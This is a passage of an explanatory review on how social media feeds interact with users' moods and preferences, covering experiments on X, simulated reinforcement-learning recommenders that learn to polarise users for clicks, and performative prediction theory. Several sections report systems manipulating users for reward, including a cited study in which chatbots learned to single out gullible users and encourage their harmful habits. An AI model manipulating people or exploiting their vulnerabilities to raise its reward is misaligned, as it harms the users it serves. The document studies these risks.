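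The loop can also occur if upset people engage with different posts but no more often overall. Suppose that calm users click 12% of neutral posts and 10% of outrage posts, while upset users click 10% of neutral posts and 12% of outrage posts. On a feed with equal numbers of each, both groups click 11% of what they see, so an experiment that counted total clicks would find no effect of mood. A myopic feed would still show the two groups different posts. The null results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that outrage is good for business than against the claim that feeds respond to mood.

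### How long the feeling lasts

The loop continues only if a feeling lasts from one batch of posts to the next or the feed keeps renewing it. Anger that fades before a person clicks on anything can't affect the ranking. If it lasts long enough to affect a few clicks, it can influence the next batch, but it can't affect how the person responds to those posts if it has faded by the time they arrive.

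On X, a feed may change a person's emotions and respond to that change within minutes. The extension in the Piccardi experiment reordered a new stretch of the feed about every 30 posts, which took participants about eight minutes to see, given their average of 158 posts in 44 minutes a day. If X's ranking takes account of what a person has just done, anger that lasted through a ten-minute visit could affect both the choice of the next posts and the person's response to them. The in-feed surveys provide little evidence of whether anger lasts that long, because they tended to appear soon after the point where the extension had changed the feed.

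Participants also answered a survey the day after the experiment ended, in which the differences in emotion were no longer significant. Piccardi and colleagues took this as a sign that the effects were probably short-lived, but the wording of the question makes that inference doubtful. According to the dataset's notes, the survey asked how often people had felt each emotion "while reading social media like Twitter/X last week", with five answers from "never" to "all the time". The answers therefore reflect remembered feelings during use, over the same period in which the in-feed surveys had found more anger. The null result could mean that people forgot, or that a change of five points on a 100-point scale is too small to move someone from "a small amount of the time" to "half the time", so it provides almost no evidence about how quickly the anger faded.

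In the two-mood example, a feeling that would soon pass can last for several sessions if the feed responds to it. One outrage item adds 0.5 to a calm user's chance of being upset in the next session. If the feed shows only neutral items after that, an upset user has a 0.4 chance of being upset in the following session and a calm user has a 0.1 chance. The difference is 0.3, so the increase shrinks to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 after one more session and to 0.045 after two. A myopic feed would instead show outrage items to the upset user, whose chance of staying upset would then be 0.8. The difference would be 0.7, and the increase would shrink only to 0.35 and then to 0.245.

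Longer experiments have not found lasting harm to how people feel in general. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. They found no significant effect on well-being, measured as satisfaction with life. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found none over six months either, although its participants reported more negative experiences on social media. Satisfaction with life changes slowly, so it could stay the same in someone whom X irritated every evening.

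These experiments kept people on the platforms and changed only the order or choice of posts. In a large experiment, Allcott and colleagues instead paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram and measured their emotional state. Deactivation removes friends' messages and photographs as well as the ranking, so its effects can't be attributed to the ranking alone.

Some of a feed's effects outlast brief anger. The day after the X experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt about two and a half degrees colder. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether that change persists. Gauthier and colleagues found a more durable change. X's ranking led users to follow conservative activists,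 and they kept following them after switching the ranking off.

A new follow affects the next day's feed whatever mood the person is in, so the ranking can shape its own future inputs without changing anyone's emotions. Twitter's earlier recommendations also influenced the chronological feed in the Milli study, because they had helped determine whom the participants followed.

### Replies to posts that people dislike

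The remaining link is how people's behavior affects what the ranking shows them next. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies this link through people's values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, who reported how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and the researchers checked which of those posts X's ranking was more likely to put in the "For You" feed.

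Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. People's own values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, so they had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. The correlation between their own values and the values that the ranking amplified was −0.15. It was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

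Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause of this result in how people behaved during the 24 hours after joining the study. People tended to like and repost posts that expressed values they shared. This tendency was much weaker for replies, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of all likes, reposts and replies, but under Twitter's 2023 weights a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

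Epstein and colleagues used this to propose a feedback loop in which a user replies to object to a post that offends their values, the ranking treats the reply as interest and shows them more such posts, and they object again. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a wish for more. Likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement in the study, went mainly to posts that matched people's values, so the study's figures do not support the article's general claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

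The behavioural evidence is also limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65 replies, and the negative correlation for Democrats comes from some of those.

The difference between the parties might also have arisen without X's ranking learning anything from users' replies. Across the whole sample, the ranking favoured posts that expressed values such as tradition and obedience to rules, and demoted posts about caring for others. If Democrats on average care less than Republicans about tradition and obedience, and more about caring for others, a ranking that treated everyone alike would suit them worse. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the study was observational and that the supply of right-wing posts on X, or something about how people react,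 might have caused the party difference.

The study also did not measure mood. People can reply calmly to a post that conflicts with their values, or get angry at one that matches them. Mood is part of the proposed loop only if the objecting replies come from people whom the posts upset and who would otherwise have scrolled past.

Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Such a test could randomly vary whether the ranking learns from a person's replies and use surveys in the feed, as Piccardi and colleagues did, to record how the person feels as the ranking adapts. None of the experiments on X described here does both. Outside researchers can use a browser extension to reorder the posts that X sends, but they cannot control what X's own model learns from.

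X does have that control, and its former head of product, Nikita Bier, has described using it. Bier wrote in response to the study in August 2026 that the part of the ranking that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that the company had known angry replies were leading people to see more of it. The previous month, X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

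If that is right, it is the most direct evidence so far that a large platform's ranking responded to its users' anger through an ordinary count of replies. The remarks that 404 Media quotes do not explain how X identified ragebait, or whether people felt less angry once there was less of it.

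## Simulated recommenders that learn to shift their users

According to Bier, X's ranking responded to angry replies by showing people more of what angered them, which did not require planning ahead. A system that did plan ahead might do better by provoking the reaction in the first place. Most research on that possibility uses simulations, in which researchers write rules for how users respond and change, then observe what a recommender learns to do.

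Most of these simulations model preference shifts, in which recommendations change what a user likes or clicks on. For example, someone might start to like cookery videos because their feed was full of them. Preferences usually change more slowly than moods and last longer, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

### Why looking ahead changes the choice

In the two-mood example, the myopic feed shows calm users neutral items. Suppose the feed instead counts clicks over two sessions. Showing a calm user the outrage item lowers expected clicks in the first session by 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, but raises the chance that the user returns upset from 0.1 to 0.6. An upset user clicks the outrage item with probability 0.30, while a calm user clicks the neutral item with probability 0.12. The expected gain in the second session is therefore (0.6 − 0.1) × (0.30 − 0.12) = 0.09 clicks, more than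 four times the first-session loss.

Over many sessions, the policy that earns the most clicks is to show everyone outrage items all the time. The table gives long-run averages.

| Policy | Sessions in which the user is upset | Clicks per session |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral items only | 14% | 0.12 |
| Myopic | 33% | 0.18 |
| Far-sighted (outrage items only) | 75% | 0.25 |

The far-sighted feed can learn to upset people without being programmed to, because its objective is to maximise clicks and the user's mood affects how many clicks come later.

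Engineers usually build far-sighted systems with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions lead to the most total reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a recommender trained this way might choose posts for their long-term influence on the user. Two groups, one including Russell, then tested the idea on simulated users, and later work mostly builds on theirs.

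### Profile, polarise, harvest

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulates a recommender that shows one user 30 posts, one at a time. It chooses each post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns one point if the user clicks. It tracks how many posts it has shown from each source and how many clicks each source has received.

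The simulation had five users. The "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. The "moderate left" user's chances were 0.3 for left-wing posts, 0.25 for centrist ones and 0.1 for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirrored these, and a centrist user had a 0.4 chance of clicking a centrist post and a 0.2 chance of clicking a left-wing or right-wing one.

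Kasirzadeh and Evans then added a rule based on field research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking left-wing posts went up by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users responded to left-wing posts in the same way, while the centrist did not change.

The recommender learned by a standard method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which estimates the total reward from taking that action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each recommendation it corrects the entry:

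Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for any action available there. The number α sets how far one experience moves an entry, and γ sets how much future reward counts. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a γ of 0.999, so a click 30 posts later counted almost as much as one now. A post's entry can therefore rise even if the post earns no reward itself, as long as it tends to lead to situations with many clicks.

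Commercial systems replace the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the table because mathematicians have proved that this version converges on the best policy, so the program should learn to shift users if doing so increased its reward. The proof assumes that the recorded situation contains everything relevant to what happens next, which was only roughly true here because the users' click probabilities were hidden.

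The trained recommender showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts in the first quarter of the session, and their responses revealed what kind of user they were. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

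By a rough estimate, this gets the recommender more clicks overall. Giving a strong-left user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. If those posts raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing posts from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75, the last 15 posts get about 11 clicks instead of six.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Their formal test compares the policy a recommender learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect preferences. If the two policies differ in any situation, the recommender exploits user tampering.

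The test also works for moods. The far-sighted feed in the two-mood example shows calm users outrage items. If nothing it showed could change a user's mood, it would show them neutral items, as the myopic feed does, so it counts as tampering. The myopic feed passes the test because it would make the same choices whether or not items could change moods. Yet its users are upset in 33% of sessions, compared with 14% if it showed only neutral items, so a feed can make people's moods worse without tampering in this sense.

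The recommender also used this strategy on four simulated users that were not used in training. It showed the centrist only what that user already liked, which Kasirzadeh and Evans take as a sign that it had identified which users it could influence. That is a fair reading, but a rule in their simulation made centrists immune to influence.

They also compared the recommender with a crude alternative that chose the first ten posts at random and then used only the source with the best click rate. It received a similar total number of clicks. This worried them because training kept producing the manipulative policy even though another did about as well. The result also suggests that a company could forbid the manipulation without losing many clicks. The comparison is imperfect, however, because about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident.

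### Two meanings of "exogenous"

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the user's hidden interests "exogenous", which in the causal sense means that no arrows enter the variable. But their causal diagram has an arrow from each recommendation to the user's interests at the next step.

They call users' interests external because these affect what users click on next but are missing from the recommender's own records. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

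A mood that a feed helped to produce is exogenous in this looser sense but not in the causal one. A reader who took the word causally would conclude that the feed could not influence the user's interests, the opposite of what the paper argues. The argument depends on that influence because it gives the system an instrumental control incentive, a way to gain reward by changing the user's interests.

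### Forecasting a shift and penalising it

Kasirzadeh and Evans showed that a recommender could learn to shift its users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues asked whether a company could predict such shifts before releasing a new recommender, and train the recommender to avoid them.

Their forecasts start from records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. A neural network learns to estimate a user's current preferences from that history, and a fixed formula turns the estimate into a probability for each choice. The network is trained only on the choices, because nobody can observe the preferences. To forecast the effect of an untried policy, the researchers use the policy to pick a list of items, then sample a choice from the predicted probabilities, add both to the history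 and repeat. Many such runs give a range of possible futures.

The method relies on assumptions about how preferences lead to choices. It also needs past data varied enough to include recommendations like those the new policy will make. A company that has run only one kind of feed would have little basis for predicting the effects of a very different one.

A forecast does not show whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues picked "safe shifts" that they trusted and measured how far a policy departed from them, without trying to define a bad shift. In one safe shift, preferences stayed as they were at the start. In the other, preferences changed as they would under a feed that chose items at random, which the researchers used as a stand-in for having no recommender.

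Write x for the item a user chose, u for the user's preferences at that moment, u₀ for their initial preferences and uʳ for those they would have had with the random feed. The engagement from an item is the product u·x, which is high when item and preferences match and negative when they are opposed. The penalised objective adds up, over the whole session,

u·x + u₀·x + uʳ·x

so the recommender does best with items that the user likes now, would have liked at the start and would have liked after a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight.

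The test used simulated users, whose preferences tended to drift towards what they expected the feed to offer. The table gives average totals, with a column for each policy and a row for each set of preferences used to judge that policy's items.

| Items judged by | Myopic | Far-sighted | Myopic, penalised | Far-sighted, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
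| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Far-sighted training without a penalty raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49. But the items' value, measured by users' initial preferences, was slightly below zero, so the system had gained the extra engagement by changing what users liked. With the penalty, that value rose to 6.21.

That improvement is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers trained the penalised recommender on the same scores they then used to judge it. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but 5.28 is 30% below 7.49, and lower than even the ordinary myopic feed's score.

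The forecasts were least reliable for the unpenalised far-sighted policy, where they were most needed. The neural network estimated the policy's value at 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true figure was −0.08, and at 2.05 by random-feed preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. A company relying on these estimates would have wrongly believed that the recommendations still suited its users' initial preferences. The network did rank the penalised policy well above the unpenalised one, so it was more useful for comparing policies than for judging one alone.

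### Myopic feeds shift people too

A feed that predicts only the next click may still be harmful. The first column of the table shows that this myopic feed also drew users away from their initial preferences and towards the same spot as the far-sighted one, though less strongly.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) uses a very simple model to show how a recommender can shift its users. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, the feed shows content that matches it, and each exposure strengthens it. Users who start slightly above 0.5 drift to 1 and those who start slightly below drift to 0, even though the feed never plans ahead. Mixing in some other content keeps opinions away from the extremes but lowers engagement.

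A longer horizon can even help users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which earns clicks today but makes people lose trust in the feed. A myopic system keeps showing it, while one with a longer horizon learns to stop. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Similarly, if upset users tended to leave a platform for good, a system with a longer horizon would be rewarded for keeping them calm. The two-mood example excludes this possibility because its users always come back.

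### Evidence beyond the two simulations

Far-sighted recommenders are now in use on real platforms. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Q-learning system that Pinterest engineers compared with a greedy one-step ranking in a test on 40 million users. With the Q-learning system, people watched 8.85% more videos, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds was 15.81% higher. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports smaller gains at the short-video company Kuaishou, including 0.131% more watch time and a 0.021% rise in the share of users returning each week.

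These results show that planning ahead can improve a recommender's performance with real people, but they don't show why. The Pinterest system might have done better by changing what users wanted or how they felt, or merely by avoiding repetition. Ben Ayed and colleagues found no change in their measures of diversity and fairness and concluded that the system had no unwanted effects. That conclusion is too broad, because they reported no measure of mood or preference shift.

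Even with good data, it is hard to tell whether a preference has shifted or was there all along. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed by promoting clips of celebrities telling them to rest. The platform boosted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and the increase in engagement persisted for weeks after the boost ended.

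Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that the campaign revealed an existing demand, which the ranking then continued to serve. But the clicks would look much the same if users had acquired a taste for celebrity videos during the campaign. The experiment does show that a temporary change to a feed can have lasting effects through what the ranking learns, and that these effects can be the opposite of what the designers intended.

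The evidence that feeds can polarise people quickly is weak. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations did not detectably polarise their attitudes. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before the survey, so the experiments could have missed slower changes. They also did not test Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, in which posts from the other side drive people back towards their own.

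Newer simulations use language models as users, so researchers don't have to write rules for how users change. In *SimUSER* (2025), simulated film fans whose feed contained only action and horror films came to rate those genres more highly, mainly after more than 20 pages of scrolling. This may show how people behave or only what the language model has learned about them, and the paper calls for more validation.

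The profiling step has also appeared in chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about habits such as drug use, and a few were gullible enough to reward it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to identify them from cues about their character and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

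Each of those conversations lasted a single turn, so the chatbot was exploiting an existing weakness. In another setting, closer to preference shift, the chatbot learned to nudge hesitant users into a harmful act, because those who went ahead had a good experience and rated its later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

People may also resist being shifted. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) prove that in their model, users who know that content influences them can limit how far their opinions drift by consuming less of it. This defence requires people to notice the influence, and most participants in the 2024 experiment on X did not, even though it had changed how angry they felt.

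### Whether the results carry over to mood

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper treats emotions as part of the same changeable "cognitive state" as preferences and beliefs, so its argument in principle covers emotions too. Most simulations that include mood don't let the feed change it as a side effect of optimizing for clicks. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) assigns each simulated user a mood and finds that happy or relaxed users give higher ratings than stressed or sad ones. *First, do no harm* (2026) gives its simulated user a level of personal crisis, which the researchers themselves raise from 0 to 1 to test whether the system cuts back on harmful content. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) warns that rewarding only engagement can lead to feedback loops in which emotionally provocative content dominates, a possibility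 neither simulation tests.

The case for transfer therefore rests on the two original simulations, and in both the researchers built in the reason that shifting users benefits the recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule that makes polarised users click more. Carroll and colleagues made users less random in their choices, and so easier to please, when their preferences lay near certain points. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to shift users. The two-mood example also builds in a benefit from shifting users, by giving upset users a 0.30 chance of clicking outrage items.

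The incentive disappears in the earlier variant, where upset users preferred outrage items exactly as much as calm users preferred neutral ones. The feed can get a 12% click rate from either group by showing it the right items, so it gets no more clicks by moving people from one mood to the other. The experiments on X found at most small effects on how much people engaged, and they do not show which version is closer to the truth.

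Moods also fade, unlike polarisation in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where losing a few clicks early on gains the recommender clicks for the rest of the session. A feed that upsets someone on Monday gains nothing from it on Tuesday if the person has calmed down overnight. In the two-mood example, a feed looking one session ahead should show a calm user the outrage item only if this increases, by more than 0.02 ÷ 0.18 (about 0.11), the chance that the user returns upset.

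Fading matters less within a session. The Pinterest system plans only until the user leaves, and it discounts future rewards steeply (γ = 0.75), so a reward ten videos ahead counts for about 6% as much as one now. Such a system could gain reward from a feeling that lasts for the next three or four videos, but not from one that returns the next day. If far-sighted feeds do exploit mood, they are more likely to do it within a session than through long campaigns to make people miserable.

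The safe-shift penalty applies less well to moods than the incentive does. A random feed is a questionable standard for a healthy mood because its effect depends on which items are available. In the two-mood example, a random feed that picks outrage items half the time leaves users upset in 47% of sessions, compared with 33% for the myopic feed. If only one item in ten is an outrage item, the random feed's figure falls to 21%. Neither of the random feed's figures measures how a person would feel without a feed.

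The user's starting mood is no better a standard. If someone opened the app upset, outrage items would suit that mood best, and a system judged by it would keep supplying them. The 2024 paper calls the equivalent problem for preferences "reward lock-in". It compares eight objectives for systems that can change what people want, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option.

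*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the size of a shift, both at each step and in total. The system would still need a baseline to measure the shift from, and according to the paper, the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. A cap on changes in mood would also limit how much a feed could cheer someone up.

A further difficulty is that the penalised objective still ranks the most upsetting policy first in the two-mood example, because a calm user is almost as likely to click an outrage item as a neutral one. For a user who starts calm, the objective adds the clicks they actually make, the clicks they would have made on the same items if they had stayed calm, and the clicks they would have made in the moods that an evenly mixed random feed produces. Showing only outrage items scores 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.19 = 0.54 per session, compared with 0.43 for the myopic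 policy and 0.35 for showing only neutral items. To protect mood, a penalty would have to be based on how people feel, perhaps measured through surveys in the feed like those in the X experiment, rather than on what they would have clicked in another mood.

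## Retraining a model on moods it helped to produce

A platform could survey people in their feeds and use the answers to train a model that forecasts their moods. The forecasts would guide what the feed showed, which would change people's moods, and the platform would then retrain the model on those moods. Unlike the far-sighted recommenders in the simulations, this system would not need to plan ahead for this to happen, because engineers routinely retrain models when new data stop resembling the old.

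Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when the model itself changes the data. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They also mention recommendations, which affect the ratings and purchases that a recommender later learns from.

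Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published. Their argument doesn't establish whether repeated retraining would find such a forecast or whether it would be desirable.

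### Stable and optimal models

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ. In causal terms, using the model is an intervention that sets the model and lets everything it affects respond. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

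PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to lower this risk. One is to fit the existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The other is to change the data into something easier to predict, which they call steering.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data D(θ) that it produced, no other model has a lower loss. Retraining on those data therefore returns the same model. This test compares all models on the same data, although each of the others would have produced different data if the platform had used it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce never contradict them.

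### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance of 1 apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε apart. The theorem defines the distance between two distributions as the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If each data point is either 0 (calm) or 1 (upset), this distance is the difference between the shares of upset users in the two distributions.

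The other two numbers describe the loss function. Strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a high γ means the data determine the best model firmly. Smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters can change when a data point moves by one unit.

The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, and the models G(θ) and G(θ′) that retraining would produce from each. It has three steps:

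1. The two sets of data are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. At any given model, the slope of the average loss therefore differs between them by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
2. G(θ) minimises the loss on the first set of data, so the slope there is zero. On the second set, the slope at G(θ) is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
3. By strong convexity, the slope on the second set grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that set's minimum, G(θ′). The slope at G(θ) is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.

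Combining the last two steps gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings any two models closer together by at least that factor. Mathematicians call such a rule a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point, which here is the stable model. After k retrainings, the distance to it is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance. (The sketch assumes that the best models are not at the edge of the permitted range, but the full proof covers that case too.)

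Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is missing. They used the credit records of 18,357 people to simulate a lender whose applicants changed some of their details to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the lender's model, and diverged when they responded strongly.

### Retraining in the two-mood example

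Suppose the feed in the two-mood example cannot tell calm users from upset ones. Its model forecasts the share of users who are upset, s, and the platform gives that share of slots to outrage items because it assumes upset users prefer them.

A calm user then has a 0.1 + 0.5s chance of being upset in the next session, and an upset user has a 0.4 + 0.4s chance. Once moods have settled, the number of people becoming upset equals the number calming down, and the share of users who are upset is

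D(s) = (0.1 + 0.5s) / (0.7 + 0.1s)

The platform starts with a forecast of zero, lets moods settle, measures them and retrains. With squared loss, the best new forecast is the share it has just measured.

| Forecast, and share of outrage items | Share of users upset once moods settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 |
| 0.143 | 0.240 |
| 0.240 | 0.304 |
| 0.304 | 0.345 |
| … | … |
| 0.414 | 0.414 |

With a loss of ½(y − s)², where y is 1 for an upset user and 0 for a calm one, β and γ are both 1, so the theorem applies if the sensitivity is below 1. The sensitivity is the maximum slope of D(s). That slope is 0.34 / (0.7 + 0.1s)², which peaks at 0.694 when s = 0, so the theorem applies. According to the theorem, four retrainings should leave the forecast within 0.096 of the stable value, and the actual gap is 0.069.

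At the stable point, the model correctly forecasts that 41.4% of users will be upset. Its recommendations have almost tripled the share of upset users, which would have been 14.3% with a feed of neutral items.

### Why accuracy does not show harmlessness

In this example, the stable model is not the optimal one. Half the expected squared error is 0.121 at the stable point and 0.071 at s = 0, where the model forecasts that nobody will be upset and the feed shows only neutral items. That forecast is wrong for one user in seven, but the error is still lower because the calmer population is much easier to predict. Choosing between these two models on accuracy alone would therefore favour the one that keeps users calmer.

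The platform would not discover this from its own data. On the moods that the stable model produced, a forecast of zero has an error of 0.207, compared with 0.121 for the stable model. An engineer who compared the two on last month's data would therefore keep the stable model, even though it upsets people. The forecast of zero gets its advantage entirely from steering, which lowers its error by 0.136, to 0.071, after the feed has changed and people have calmed down.

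Perdomo and colleagues also proved that under certain conditions, stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters. This limit keeps the models close when sensitivity is low. In the two-mood example, L is 1 and the limit is 1.39, which is uninformative because forecasts range only from 0 to 1 and so can never differ by more than 1.

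Training for accuracy could just as easily favour upsetting people. When a forecast matches the true share u of upset users, half the expected squared error is ½u(1 − u), which is highest when half the users are upset and zero when all or none of them are. A platform can therefore reduce its error by making moods uniform, whichever mood that is. If an upset user who sees an outrage item had a 0.95 chance of staying upset, instead of 0.8, and nothing else in the table changed, a feed of only outrage items would keep 92% of users upset. A forecast that everyone is upset would then have an error of 0.038, compared with 0.071 for neutral items, so the most accurate model would be the most harmful one.

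A forecast is calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may choose at random between several models can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if people's responses change abruptly, provided that the forecasts affect the outcome but not the inputs. However, these forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible.

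In Perdomo's example, the chance of the event is 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. Mixing forecasts of 0.5 and very slightly more gives almost perfect calibration, but the expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast here can give. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, gives an error of only 0.01. If the event is that a user is upset, the calibrated mixture leaves about half of users upset, while forecasting 0 leaves 1% upset and forecasting 1 leaves 99% upset. Calibration doesn't favour either of these accurate forecasts, and their squared errors are equal.

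*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, lists inflated performance measures among the risks of performative prediction. In one of its examples, a hospital model predicts that a patient will die. If doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction, so the model's measured performance can improve as it does more harm.

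Most feeds predict clicks rather than moods, which can make the problem even harder to detect. The myopic feed in the two-mood example sorts users perfectly by mood. Its recommendations change how many users are upset, but not how likely an upset user is to click an outrage item, so retraining would always produce the same click predictions. The model would be accurate and stable from the start, even though it upsets more people than a neutral feed would.

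The framework allows any loss function, so a platform could instead choose one that counts upset users directly. Retraining would not help reduce this loss, because the number of upset users in a fixed dataset is the same whatever the model predicts. Every model would therefore count as stable. To reduce the loss, the platform would have to try different feeds and compare how people felt, as researchers did on X.

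### Feeds that switch at a threshold

The convergence theorem applies only if moods respond gradually to changes in the model. Many systems act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold, as when a school offers extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is low. A tiny change in the prediction can then cause a large change in the outcome.

A feed that maximised clicks would behave this way in the two-mood example. If the feed could not tell users apart, outrage items would get more clicks than neutral ones whenever more than about 9% of users were upset. Even a neutral feed leaves 14.3% upset, so after one retraining the platform would switch entirely to outrage items. The upset share would rise to 75%, and the next forecast, 0.75, would be stable. That forecast's error is 0.094, lower than the earlier stable model's 0.121, although far more people are upset.

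With other thresholds, retraining never settles. Suppose the platform shows outrage items when the forecast share of upset users is 30% or less, and neutral items when it is higher. After a low forecast, 75% of users are upset. The retrained model then forecasts 75%, so the feed switches to neutral items and the share falls back to 14.3%. The forecast keeps alternating between those two values, and no single model is stable.

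In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty by letting the platform choose at random among several models. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have done better on the pooled data the mixture produced. They prove that common learning methods, such as gradient descent, yield a stable mixture however people respond.

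In the example, the platform could forecast exactly 30% for 26% of the time and slightly more than 30% for the rest, keeping each forecast long enough for moods to settle. On average, 30% of users would be upset, as forecast, but the share in each period would settle at either 75% or 14.3%. The mixture is stable as a forecasting method, but users' moods still swing between these two levels.

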